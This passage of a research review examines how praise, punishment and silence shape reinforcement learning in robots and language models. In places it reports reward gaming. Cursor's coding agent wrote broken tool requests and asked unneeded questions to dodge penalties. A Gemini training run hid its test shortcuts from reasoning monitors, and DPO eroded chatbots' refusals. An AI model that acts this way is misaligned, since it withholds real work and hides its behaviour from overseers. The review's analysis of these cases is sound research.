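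These trainers had taught a myopic learner, and they might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live experiment in which online workers taught a robot to cross a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 steps. They randomly assigned each person to a robot with gamma at 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and analysed results from 42 people. Each session ended when the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. The program recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step, so the robot behaved almost optimally for the rewards it had learned.

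The robots did worse as gamma rose. Significantly fewer reached the goal five times with gamma at 0.9 or 1 than with gamma at 0, although the difference between 0 and 0.7 could be due to chance. Among robots with the same gamma, those that never reached the goal had received more praise relative to punishment than those that did. Knox and Stone then searched the learned rewards for positive circuits and found at least one for 35 of the 42 trainers, or 83%. The article's overview gives 86.6%, which doesn't match that count.

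Some trainers seem to have adapted. With gamma at 0, all trainers gave more praise than punishment, whereas with gamma at 0.99 or 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer complained that the robot responded only to the punishment key. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, by contrast, teachers kept praising learners that circled. Adapting was often not enough, since half of the trainers who gave more punishment than praise still created a positive circuit. Those who avoided one all gave less than 0.63 points of praise for every point of punishment.

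A designer could rule out positive circuits by making every reward negative, so that the robot gets the most reward by ending the run quickly. Knox and Stone reject this because it works only if every way of ending the run is a success. If a pit were closer than the goal, the robot would head for the pit, and the trainer would have no way to tell it that one ending was better than the other.

### A task that never ends

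A robot that reaches the goal receives no further praise. Knox and Stone avoided this by sending the robot back to the start each time it reached the goal and letting it keep collecting reward. In the example above, walking the route repeatedly earns 1 point per step forever. With gamma at 0.99, the return is 100, twice the return from circling.

If the trainer adds the same amount c to every reward in a task without an end, the return of every policy rises by c ÷ (1 − gamma), so the best policy stays the same. If the run ends at the goal, a positive c favours policies that take longer to get there. Letting the task continue after the goal therefore stops uniformly generous praise from rewarding delay. It does not help if a loop earns more per step than the full route, for example because the trainer praises the robot especially warmly at one corner.

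When Knox and Stone repeated the live experiment with this change, using results from 107 people, the robots performed about equally well with gamma at 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. Robots with gamma at 1 did somewhat worse, as expected, since endless sums of reward are hard to compare without discounting. More praise no longer went with failure, and with gamma at 0.9 or below, the more successful robots had received a higher share of praise.

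The robots with gamma at 0.99 also learned something about the goal itself. Knox and Stone took the robots that had reached the goal five times and started each one from ten different squares off the best route. Of the 19 such robots with gamma at 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten squares. They then blocked the best route just before the goal, much like the blocked corridor that stops a TAMER robot. Nine of the 19 found another way within 100 steps, compared with one of 14 with gamma at 0.9, one of 12 with gamma at 1, and none with gamma below 0.9. The test from other squares is less conclusive than the blocked route, because robots with different discount factors may have visited those squares more or less often during training.

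These results depended on a program that could keep the values of all 30 squares up to date. Larger tasks have too many states for that, so most algorithms concentrate on states near the learner's current position. Knox and Stone tested a planner of this kind, which repeatedly simulated 40-step paths from the robot's current square. With gamma at 0.99 and no end to the task, the robot first reached the goal after an average of 272 steps, compared with 93 when the program updated every square.

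The surplus of praise is the likely cause. Every square starts with a value of 0, and squares near the robot soon gain positive values because people mostly give praise. Squares that the planner hasn't reached stay at 0, which is lower, so the robot returns to familiar squares. The trainer then has no chance to praise steps near the goal, although that praise might have drawn the robot there. Higher starting values would encourage exploration, but Knox and Stone warn that too much exploration would frustrate trainers because they would see the robot repeatedly ignore their feedback.

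In a version of the task with a pit close to the start, the local planner did better than the full planner when runs ended at the goal or the pit. Knox and Stone suspect this was only because the local planner was worse at finding positive circuits. They recommend a low gamma for current applications and suggest research on far-sighted learning in tasks without an end.

### When the trainer says nothing

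In the grid experiments, the program updated its predictions after every step even when the trainer pressed no key, so silence counted as a reward of 0. The mountain car models skipped steps without feedback, and COACH leaves the policy unchanged when there is no feedback. Under each rule, silence means the same thing for every trainer. But a dog trainer who works with treats withholds the treat when the dog gets something wrong, while a supervisor who speaks up only about mistakes uses silence as approval.

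In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) studied how people use silence when they train a virtual dog. The dog stood in the middle of the screen, and every two seconds a rat approached from one of 12 points around the edges. The dog ran towards one of the four edges and chased the rat away if it picked the right one. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Loftin and colleagues sorted the training sessions by whether people responded to more than half of the dog's right actions and more than half of its wrong ones.

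| Strategy | Usual response to a right action | Usual response to a wrong action | Sessions with volunteers | Sessions with paid online workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Praise | Punishment | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | Praise | Silence | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 | 10 |

Volunteers used silence as criticism in more than half of their sessions, but paid workers did so in only about a ninth of theirs. The volunteers came from a game design class, a computer science mailing list and online groups for dog training, where rewarding without punishing is a familiar method. The paid workers received a bonus if the dog reached 90% accuracy, which gave them a reason to respond to everything. Either difference could explain the gap. The learner's appearance made little difference. In some paid sessions the learner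 was a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog, and the balanced strategy accounted for between 83% and 88% of sessions with each of the four. The researchers had expected people to be more reluctant to punish a dog.

Loftin and colleagues built a program called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) that takes the trainer's strategy into account. It assumes that the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε (epsilon). The trainer stays silent with probability μ+ after an action that seems right and with probability μ− after one that seems wrong. The chance of silence is then

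after a right action: (1 − ε) × μ+ + ε × μ−

after a wrong action: ε × μ+ + (1 − ε) × μ−

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the trainer is reward-focused, with μ+ at 0.1 and μ− at 0.9. Silence then follows a correct action with probability 0.18 and an incorrect one with probability 0.82. If the dog runs left and the program initially gives each of the four directions a 25% chance of being correct, one silence lowers the chance for left to about 7% and raises the others to 31% each. If the trainer is punishment-focused, the two values of μ are swapped, and the same silence raises the chance for left to 60%. With a balanced trainer, μ+ and μ− are equal, so silence leaves the chances unchanged.

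SABL needs to know the strategy in advance, and a wrong assumption would turn criticism into approval. An extended version, I-SABL, estimates the strategy during training. Suppose repeated praise has shown that the dog should run left when the rat comes from the left. If the trainer usually said nothing when the dog ran elsewhere in that situation, silence probably means "wrong" in other situations too. The program switches between estimating the strategy from its current idea of the right actions and choosing the right actions in light of that strategy, until its choices stop changing. For each situation, it picks the action with the highest value of

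α × (praises − punishments) + β × silences

Here α is the weight on explicit feedback. The weight β is positive if the trainer seems to stay silent mainly after right actions, and negative if mainly after wrong ones.

In their studies with people, Loftin and colleagues found that both programs could learn with less feedback than programs that treated feedback as numbers to maximise. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin et al., 2014) reports similar results with simulated trainers, including on tasks where one action affects the next. In the task people taught, the dog's choice did not affect where the next rat appeared, so the studies with people tested how to interpret silence but not how to plan ahead.

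The Pac-Man study by Cederborg and colleagues seems to show the opposite. Its teachers were silent for 30% of the moves on average, and the learner did best when the program counted silence as approval. This was true even for the half of the teachers who were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. The other half were told that silence would count as approval, and their feedback became less useful, with average scores on the two boards 15 and 42 points lower than under the original instructions.

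But the recorded moves came from the experimenters and were better than random. When Cederborg and colleagues ignored the teachers and labelled every recorded move "good", the learner did better than when they labelled every move "bad". Counting silence as approval may therefore have helped just by steering the learner towards a competent player's moves. Loftin's virtual dog started with no knowledge and had to guess among four directions, so most of its early moves were wrong. A program that interprets silence needs to estimate how often the learner is right, as well as the trainer's habits.

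### When the learner does nothing

Penalties also give a learner a reason to do nothing itself. Cursor, a company that makes an AI-assisted code editor, used this deliberately in Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. Too many bad suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing none. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

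0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is greater than 0 only if p is above 0.25, so a model that maximises reward makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. In general, the threshold is the size of the penalty divided by the sum of the reward and the penalty. Doubling the penalty to 0.5 would raise the threshold to 40%. Without a penalty, the model would gain by making any suggestion that had some chance of acceptance. With a penalty but no reward for acceptance, it would do best to make no suggestions.

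In practice, Cursor's reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code. The company trains on its users' reactions and needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If both figures are relative changes for the same amount of work, the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same, at 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01 times the old number. In that case, the model mostly cut suggestions that users would have rejected.

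Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned to avoid penalties in ways the company had not intended. Composer can read files, run commands and change code. Cursor trains it on signals from real users and releases a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with this training. One involved the requests Composer writes to use tools, such as a program that reads a file. The developers originally discarded examples in which a request was in the wrong format, so those examples never brought a negative reward. Composer learned to write broken requests on tasks where it was likely to fail.

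The training update can produce this behaviour without any planning by the model. Penalising a failed attempt makes it less likely, which makes other responses more likely, including broken requests. The developers had thrown out the examples with broken requests, so no update made broken requests less likely again. They fixed the problem by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

The other problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalised for code it did not write. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The developers wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but nothing in the reward eventually made further questions a bad choice, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The developers noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward. Meta's chatbots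 asked too few questions, but in both cases the signal did not measure whether a question led to a better result.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in simulation, because users who want to get work done won't tolerate it. That seems more convincing for broken requests than for questions, since a user can easily mistake an unnecessary question for carefulness, and it was the company's monitoring that revealed the problem.

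### Penalising what a model writes about its shortcuts

A penalty can also teach a model to hide a behaviour. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes shows that the model is about to take a shortcut, such as satisfying an automatic test without solving the task. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and the model loses 0.5 whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. A mentioned shortcut then earns 0.5, less than the honest attempt, but an unmentioned one still earns 1, so the model earns the most by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

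Google observed this effect after accidentally applying an automatic penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common.

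In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it does not show that the penalty caused the additional shortcuts, because a model can learn those from the task's reward alone.

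## Training language models on successes, failures or both

When a program can check answers, researchers can separate praise from punishment completely by training one copy of a language model only on its right answers and another only on its wrong ones. Most of the evidence about sign in language models comes from such experiments, usually on mathematics problems. Using a program removes the habits of human trainers, who praise more than they punish and differ in what they mean by silence, so the experiments isolate the effect of sign. It also removes human error, which can reverse the result of training. In the mathematical model of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), accuracy rises towards 100% if the checker is more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one. If the checker is more likely to approve a wrong answer, the same algorithm reduces accuracy to zero.

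Researchers call training only on successes *positive sample reinforcement* and training only on failures *negative sample reinforcement*.

### How one update moves the alternatives

A language model gives every possible next token a score. It turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) work out how rewarding or punishing one token changes all the scores.

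Call the probability of the token that the model wrote p, and the probability of some other token q. Raising the written token's own score increases both its share and the total, so p grows at a rate of p − p², or p × (1 − p). Raising another token's score increases only the total, so p shrinks at a rate of p × q. An update that rewards the written token therefore moves the scores in proportion to

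written token: +p × (1 − p)

every other token: −p × q

A punishment moves every score in the opposite direction from a reward. Suppose the model gives probability 0.6 to a wrong token, and 0.3 and 0.1 to two others that lead to a right answer.

| | Wrong token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Change in score after punishing the wrong token | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
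| Change in score after rewarding the second token | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.03 |
| Probability after many small punishments | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Probability after many small rewards | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.04 |

The last two rows show the result of repeating each update until the wrong token's probability falls to 0.10. Punishment raises the other tokens according to the probabilities the model already gave them, so the second token gains most and the third remains a viable option. Reward concentrates probability on the rewarded token, and the third token loses more than half of its share even though it was also correct.

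The difference depends on which tokens the model writes. If it also wrote the third token and earned a reward, the scores would move by −0.06, −0.03 and +0.09. Adding this to the update for the second token gives −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06, which is the same update as punishing the wrong token. Punishing one token is therefore the same as rewarding all its alternatives at once. If a model could try every possible answer before each update, training on successes and training on failures would do the same thing, but real training uses only a handful of attempts per problem. As a result, rewarding the right answers a model writes makes the right answers it didn't write less likely, while punishing its wrong answers makes every other answer more likely, including mistakes it has not made yet.

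Penalizing a language model's wrong answers does little damage to its ordinary language. When a wrong answer contains a token with a probability of 0.99, such as a word that grammar requires, the penalty on that token is scaled by only 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The updates also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

### Training on failures alone

Zhu and colleagues tested this on two Qwen models, using 7,500 mathematics problems and eight attempts per problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Measuring it at a high k shows whether a model can still find correct answers that it rarely produces. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, 64 attempts will include a solution about 96% of the time, but if training stops it from ever producing that solution, more attempts will not help.

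| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, with the standard algorithm PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Both, with successes weighted 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

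A model trained only on its failures scored within a point of one trained with PPO on the first attempt at the MATH test, and it still solved as many problems in 256 attempts as it had before training. Training only on successes lowered the score at 256 attempts by 5.7 points. The AIME results at 256 attempts are much less certain because the competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is just two problems.

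The other model, Qwen3-4B, can answer with or without writing out long reasoning. With reasoning off, failure-only training brought its first-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reached before this training with reasoning on. Punishing errors was enough to bring out an ability the model already had, whereas success-only training did not improve its accuracy.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports a related asymmetry in models trained on both signs. The part of the update that comes from punished attempts is closer to the direction of the whole update, at an average angle of 28.0 degrees, than the part from rewarded attempts, at 40.5 degrees. Punished attempts therefore have more influence on the update's direction, but they are not necessarily responsible for the model's improvement.

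Zhu and colleagues also found that the model got noticeably worse after hundreds of failure-only updates, while the version with a small weight on successes did not. They mainly tested Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning before any such training.

### Where one sign was not enough

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models with a larger set of problems and 300 training steps. Only the mathematics model that Zhu's team had also used improved with either sign alone, and it improved more with both. At 32 attempts, its failure-only version matched but did not beat the version trained on both signs.

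Training on only successes or only failures harmed the other two models. Qwen3-8B-Base, which had only general pretraining, learned to guess the answer without working it out when trained on successes, and produced garbled text when trained on failures. The third model, a Qwen model that had already learned to reason from examples written by the larger DeepSeek-R1, got worse when trained on either alone and improved steadily only when trained on both.

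Failure-only training can produce garbled text because each punishment moves probability from the tokens the model wrote to all the others. In a model with strong mathematical habits, most of that probability goes to other sensible steps. In a weaker model, repeated punishment eventually raises the probability of tokens that make no sense in context, and there are no rewards to counteract this. Success-only training encourages guessing because it rewards lucky guesses and never penalises unlucky ones. It also made answers shorter, while failure-only training made them longer.

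Tang and colleagues looked for a better balance by multiplying the advantages of one sign by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 and leaving the other unchanged. Only the ratio between the two weights mattered much, so doubling the weight on successes had about the same effect as halving the weight on failures. A positive-to-negative ratio of 0.5 gave the best results on problems outside the training set. They ran this search on only one model, the mathematics model that tolerated either sign.

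Their final method, A3PO, does not use that ratio. It gives extra weight to certain tokens of both signs: the least likely fifth in right answers and the most likely fifth in wrong ones. Rewarding a token that the model thought unlikely keeps an unusual route open, and punishing a token that it was confident about makes it reconsider. The advantages of these tokens are multiplied by

the larger of 1 and 2 − 0.005 × (training step)

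The weight starts at double its normal value, falls to 1.5 times after 100 steps and returns to normal after 200. It has to fade because the software that generates answers and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Heavy punishment widens this gap, and a wide gap can make training collapse.

Across five tests, A3PO scored on average 3.3 to 4.6 points higher than DAPO, the standard method it builds on. Keeping the extra weight for the whole run lowered the score on three mathematics tests by 1.4 points. The absolute scores are probably a little too high, because Tang and colleagues used the same tests to choose the best version of each model and to report results.

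### Questions without one right answer

Outside mathematics, an answer is seldom simply right or wrong. *EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied open-ended medical questions in Chinese. Its program generated four answers to each question and scored them on their format, their overlap in wording and meaning with a reference answer, and a language model's rating of their reasoning. It counted answers that scored at or above the group's average as successes, so a good answer could count as a failure if the other three were better.

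They also made the weight on successes depend on the model's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over its options:

weight on successes = 0.2 × (entropy now ÷ entropy at the start)

Successes count for less as the model narrows its choices and for more if it becomes erratic. Failures always have a weight of 1. The table gives average scores for wording and meaning, both for single answers and for the best of eight.

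| Weight on successes and failures | Urology, Qwen3-8B | General medicine, Qwen3-8B | Urology, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 0.635 | 0.457 | 0.624 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.655 | 0.503 | 0.657 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.672 | 0.508 | not tested |
| 0.1 and 1 | 0.661 | 0.518 | 0.668 |
| Failures only | 0.662 | 0.521 | 0.614 |
| Weight set by entropy | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.675 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that failures should count five times as much as successes. This holds for the urology questions with one model. On general medicine, failure-only training came first with that model and last with the other. Several of the gaps are also too small to trust, because the researchers list the equal weighting twice and its two averages differ by 0.007 on urology and 0.005 on general medicine.

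The choice of measure matters more. These averages exclude the quality scores assigned by a language model, which for general medicine were 0.783 for success-only training, 0.649 for equal weighting and 0.544 for failure-only training. Success-only training was the best option if a doctor's answer should score well on this quality rating, but the worst if it should resemble the reference text.

### Rewarding the unlikely success

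*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines why success-only training narrows a model. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of every rewarded answer by the same factor, so an answer that started at 3% gains three times as much probability as one that started at 1%.

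That alone would leave the ratio between the two at three to one. The harm comes when the model never writes a rare correct answer during training, so that answer is never rewarded. In eight attempts, an answer with a 30% probability appears at least once about 94% of the time, one with a 10% probability about 57%, and one with a 1% probability only about 8%. The same bias has the opposite effect on wrong answers. Training punishes the most common mistakes most, so the probabilities of different mistakes become more equal.

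The remedy adjusts each answer's advantage by its log-probability, with a different sign for right and wrong answers:

right answer: advantage − a × log(probability of the answer)

wrong answer: advantage + b × log(probability of the answer)

In one task, Gai and colleagues set a to 0.03 and b to 0.01. A right answer with a log-probability of −20 then gets a bonus of 0.6, and a rarer one at −40 gets 1.2. Wrong answers with the same log-probabilities lose an extra 0.2 and 0.4, which discourages the model from producing many different unusual mistakes.

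On mathematics tests, this adjustment raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points over GRPO, a standard algorithm that uses both positive and negative signals. The models included Ministral-8B, which is not from the Qwen family. With up to 8,192 attempts per problem, ordinary GRPO ended 3.8 points below the untrained model, while the adjusted version ended 1.6 points above it.

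A3PO and differential smoothing both give unlikely successes more weight, but they treat failures differently. A3PO, which works on single tokens, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, while differential smoothing, which works on whole answers, adds to the penalty for rare ones. Each team found that removing its own treatment of failures made results worse. None of these studies compared the two methods directly, so the evidence for boosting rare successes is better than the evidence for any particular way of grading failures.

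### What reconciles the results

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. Training only on failures works when most of the answers left after removing an error are sound, as they are when a model already has a strong grounding in the task. It also works better in short runs than in long ones. Zhu's team saw a decline after hundreds of updates, and Tang's team saw the damage grow as training went on.

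The value of variety also depends on the task. Gai and colleagues counted the distinct solutions to problems in four sets and added a general bonus for entropy. The bonus raised pass@8 by 3.4% in Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Countdown problems had 15.7 solutions on average. The bonus lowered pass@8 by 6% on mathematics problems, which had 3.7 solutions, and by 9% on logic puzzles, which had 1.5. Punishing failures preserves variety, so it should be most useful where problems have many right answers or users can make many attempts.

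The recommended weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Zhu's method gives each right answer +0.1 and each wrong one −1. With one right answer in eight, the failures outweigh the success by 70 to 1, but with six right, they outweigh the successes by only about 3 to 1. The other two teams start from advantages measured against the group's average, so successes and failures balance before any weighting. With one right answer in eight, for example, the right answer gets +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each, so the two sides have totals of equal size. A ratio of 0.5 therefore always gives one side half the total weight of the other.

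Under this second scheme, the rarer outcome automatically gets more weight. *Beyond Variance* (2026) builds on this by pairing a problem the model seldom solves with one it seldom fails, so that every update contains a rare success and a rare failure. Judging from these studies, the safest choice for a developer who cannot search for the best weighting is to train on both successes and failures, with somewhat less weight on successes, provided that the model generated the answers itself and the checker is reliable.

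### Learning from separate good and bad labels

Neither condition is certain when the signal comes from people, and the sign itself is less clear. As Zhu and colleagues point out, programs often subtract the average from a reward model's scores, so the same answer can count as a success in a weak batch and a failure in a strong one. A thumbs up or down has a fixed sign, but direct preference optimisation (DPO) cannot use it because DPO needs two answers to the same request.

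Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a method for such labels. They named it Kahneman-Tversky Optimization after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. For each answer, let r be the logarithm of its probability now divided by its probability under the starting model. Let z be the average of the same quantity over the model's own answers, which shows how far the model has drifted in general. Training maximises

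good answer: weight × S(beta × (r − z))

bad answer: weight × S(beta × (z − r))

where S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest in the middle. If the model makes a good answer likelier only by drifting in a way that raises everything like it, z rises as well and nothing is gained. It has to learn what distinguishes the good answer.

The flat ends of KTO's curve limit the effect of labelling mistakes. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the model considers an answer labelled "good" extremely unlikely, with r − z at −50. The push on that answer is then less than 3% of its maximum. This helps if the label was a mistake, but if the answer was good and hard to learn, the model learns too little from it. DPO instead pushes hardest on the pairs where the model most strongly favours the rejected answer.

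In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as DPO or better, even though Ethayarajh and colleagues made most of its labels by splitting up comparisons, which discarded the information about which answers had been paired. With one 7-billion-parameter model, switching from DPO to KTO raised the score on school mathematics from 40.0% to 53.5%. With another model, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. This tolerance of imbalance is useful because users rarely give equal numbers of good and bad ratings.

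The weights make up for the imbalance. The researchers found it generally best to keep

(weight on good × number of good) ÷ (weight on bad × number of bad)

between 1 and 1.5. With one good example for every ten bad ones, each good example should therefore count 10 to 15 times as much as a bad one. Halving the weight on good examples in balanced data lowered the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 30.5%. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that bad examples might deserve more weight where avoiding harm is the main aim, as with toxic language.

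This is the opposite of the advice from the mathematics experiments, likely because the answers come from different sources. When a model trains on its own attempts, its successes are things it can already do, and its failures are mistakes it actually makes. KTO's examples came from fixed collections, where a good answer may show the model something new and a bad one may be something it would never have written.

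### When the preferred answer falls too

The rejected answer in a comparison is a kind of failure, and training a model to make it less likely can have side effects. DPO rewards a wider gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, and the gap can widen while both fall. If the preferred answer drops from 50% to 40% and the rejected one from 40% to 5%, the preferred answer goes from 1.25 times as likely as the rejected one to eight times as likely. The combined probability of all other answers rises from 10% to 55%.

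Training a language model to prefer one response to another can make the preferred response less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained small models on a single question to prefer one word to another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and the words that became more likely included "Yes".

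This could not happen if each word's score were independent, as in the three-token example, but in a real model the scores depend on shared internal features. In a toy example, two numbers describe each word: (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes it in the direction of the difference between them, (0, −1). Their shared negative meaning cancels out. Multiplying each word's two numbers by the corresponding numbers of the push and adding the results gives the change in its score. "No" stays the same, "Never" loses 1 and "Yes" gains 1.

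The same effect made two chatbots refuse fewer unsafe requests after training meant only to make them refuse. Razin and colleagues had each chatbot write pairs of answers to unsafe requests and used an automatic judge that favored refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

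Two remedies worked. One adds a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, in effect adding some success-only training. The other drops pairs whose answers have similar internal representations in the model. Training on only the 5% of pairs that differed most raised refusals more than the added term did. Developers who collect comparisons should therefore prefer pairs that clearly differ, even though close pairs seem more informative.

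### Are prohibitions easier to specify than preferences?

Generalizing from the success of negative signals, Quan Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that no finite set of comparisons can capture what makes one answer better than another. That depends on who is asking, what they know and what they need, and these considerations affect one another. Models instead learn surface signs of quality, such as agreement with the user. On Cheng's account, errors are separate, checkable and the same in every context. Each prohibition rules out some possible answers without readmitting others, so with enough prohibitions only acceptable answers remain. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still need positive feedback.

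Cheng's paper contains no experiments, and the results it relies on support it only weakly. In mathematics, a single check labels each answer right or wrong. Training only on failures succeeded there because of how updates spread probability, not because errors are easier to define. Cheng also takes KTO's weighting as a sign that negative labels carry more information, but KTO's default weights are equal, and its best results used weights that favoured good examples.

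In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, which Cheng describes as mainly negative. But the model also learns from its revised answers and from choices between answers, so the method cannot isolate the effect of prohibitions.

When training makes one output less likely, it makes others more likely, which the picture of a shrinking space leaves out. Qwen3-8B-Base eventually produced garbled text when trained only on failures. In the safety experiment, which used comparisons rather than pure prohibitions, making one refusal less likely also made harmful answers more likely. Even a perfectly enforced list of prohibitions would permit an empty reply. Cursor's coding agent similarly avoided penalties for its edits by asking questions.

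Prohibitions also sometimes depend on context. Cheng's examples include generating malware and revealing private information, but a security team may need a harmless sample of an attack, and a patient may ask for their own records. Flattery is even harder to handle, because people who enjoy a flattering answer are unlikely to report it as an error. Asking them what is wrong might therefore not remove the bias toward flattery found in comparisons.

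Cheng predicts that more capable models will give shorter, denser answers because they have learned more about what to leave out. In training experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues, however, punishing failures made answers longer and rewarding successes made them shorter. The claim is more plausible for errors that a reader can check against a fact or a format. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same answers and the same amount of time, asking one group to mark errors and the other to choose the better answer, and comparing the models trained on each set of judgements.

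## Methods for combining different kinds of feedback

When several signals are combined by turning each into a number and adding the numbers, the result depends on the units. Suppose a reward model trained on ratings from 1 to 10 gives the path over the rug a 7 and the path through the side room a 4, while another, trained on comparisons, gives them 0 and 1. The sums are 7 and 5, so the robot crosses the rug. If the rater had expressed the same opinions on a scale from 0.1 to 1, the first model's scores would have been 0.7 and 0.4 and the sums 0.7 and 1.4, so the robot would have taken the side room.

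Putting the models on a common scale, as Metz and colleagues did before averaging their six types of feedback, prevents one model from counting more just because its numbers are larger. It also gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. Meta uses its predictions of user reactions only to rank answers, which avoids the need for common units but ignores how large the differences are.

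A designer can instead weigh each answer by how strongly it supports each conclusion. Suppose the side room is either better than the rug by 1 or worse by 1, with equal probability, and a person picks it in a comparison. With beta at 1, that choice is 2.72 times as likely if the side room is better than if it is worse. Suppose also that the rater's marks are twice as likely if the rug is better. Dividing 2.72 by 2 gives odds of 1.36 to 1 for the side room, a probability of 58%, whatever scale the rater used. But the designer has to know how reliable each source is, and the two answers have to be separate pieces of evidence.

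### Joining approval with a task's reward

TAMER learns quickly from approval but often levels off below programs that learn from the task's reward. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried eight ways of getting the benefits of both in mountain car. The human training came first and left behind a fixed model of predicted approval, which then influenced a Sarsa(λ) learner. They used two such models, one from a trainer near the middle of a group of 19 and one from the best trainer. Four of the eight methods worked well:

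| Method | How predicted approval enters |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The program adds weight × approval to the task's reward |
| Q augmentation | It adds weight × approval to its value estimates, both when it chooses and when it learns |
| Action biasing | It adds weight × approval to its value estimates only when it chooses an action |
| Control sharing | With some probability it takes the most approved action, and otherwise it chooses as usual |

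Action biasing earned the most task reward over 500 runs with both models, followed by control sharing. With the best trainer's model, only these two methods earned more over all the runs than a program that simply followed the trainer's predicted approval.

One of the weaker methods used potential-based shaping, with the highest predicted approval in each state as the potential, and had very little effect. Knox and Stone infer that approval shows which action is better in a given state but gives little information about which states are better. The trainers may also have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about states.

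*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) tested the four successful methods again on mountain car and on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Action biasing and control sharing again beat both the task-reward learner and the approval-only program. Reward shaping made no significant difference to pole balancing, even at the best weight tried. Across the tasks, methods did better the more directly they affected the choice of action, and worse the more they changed what the program learned from each step. Q augmentation, which does both, performed between the two extremes.

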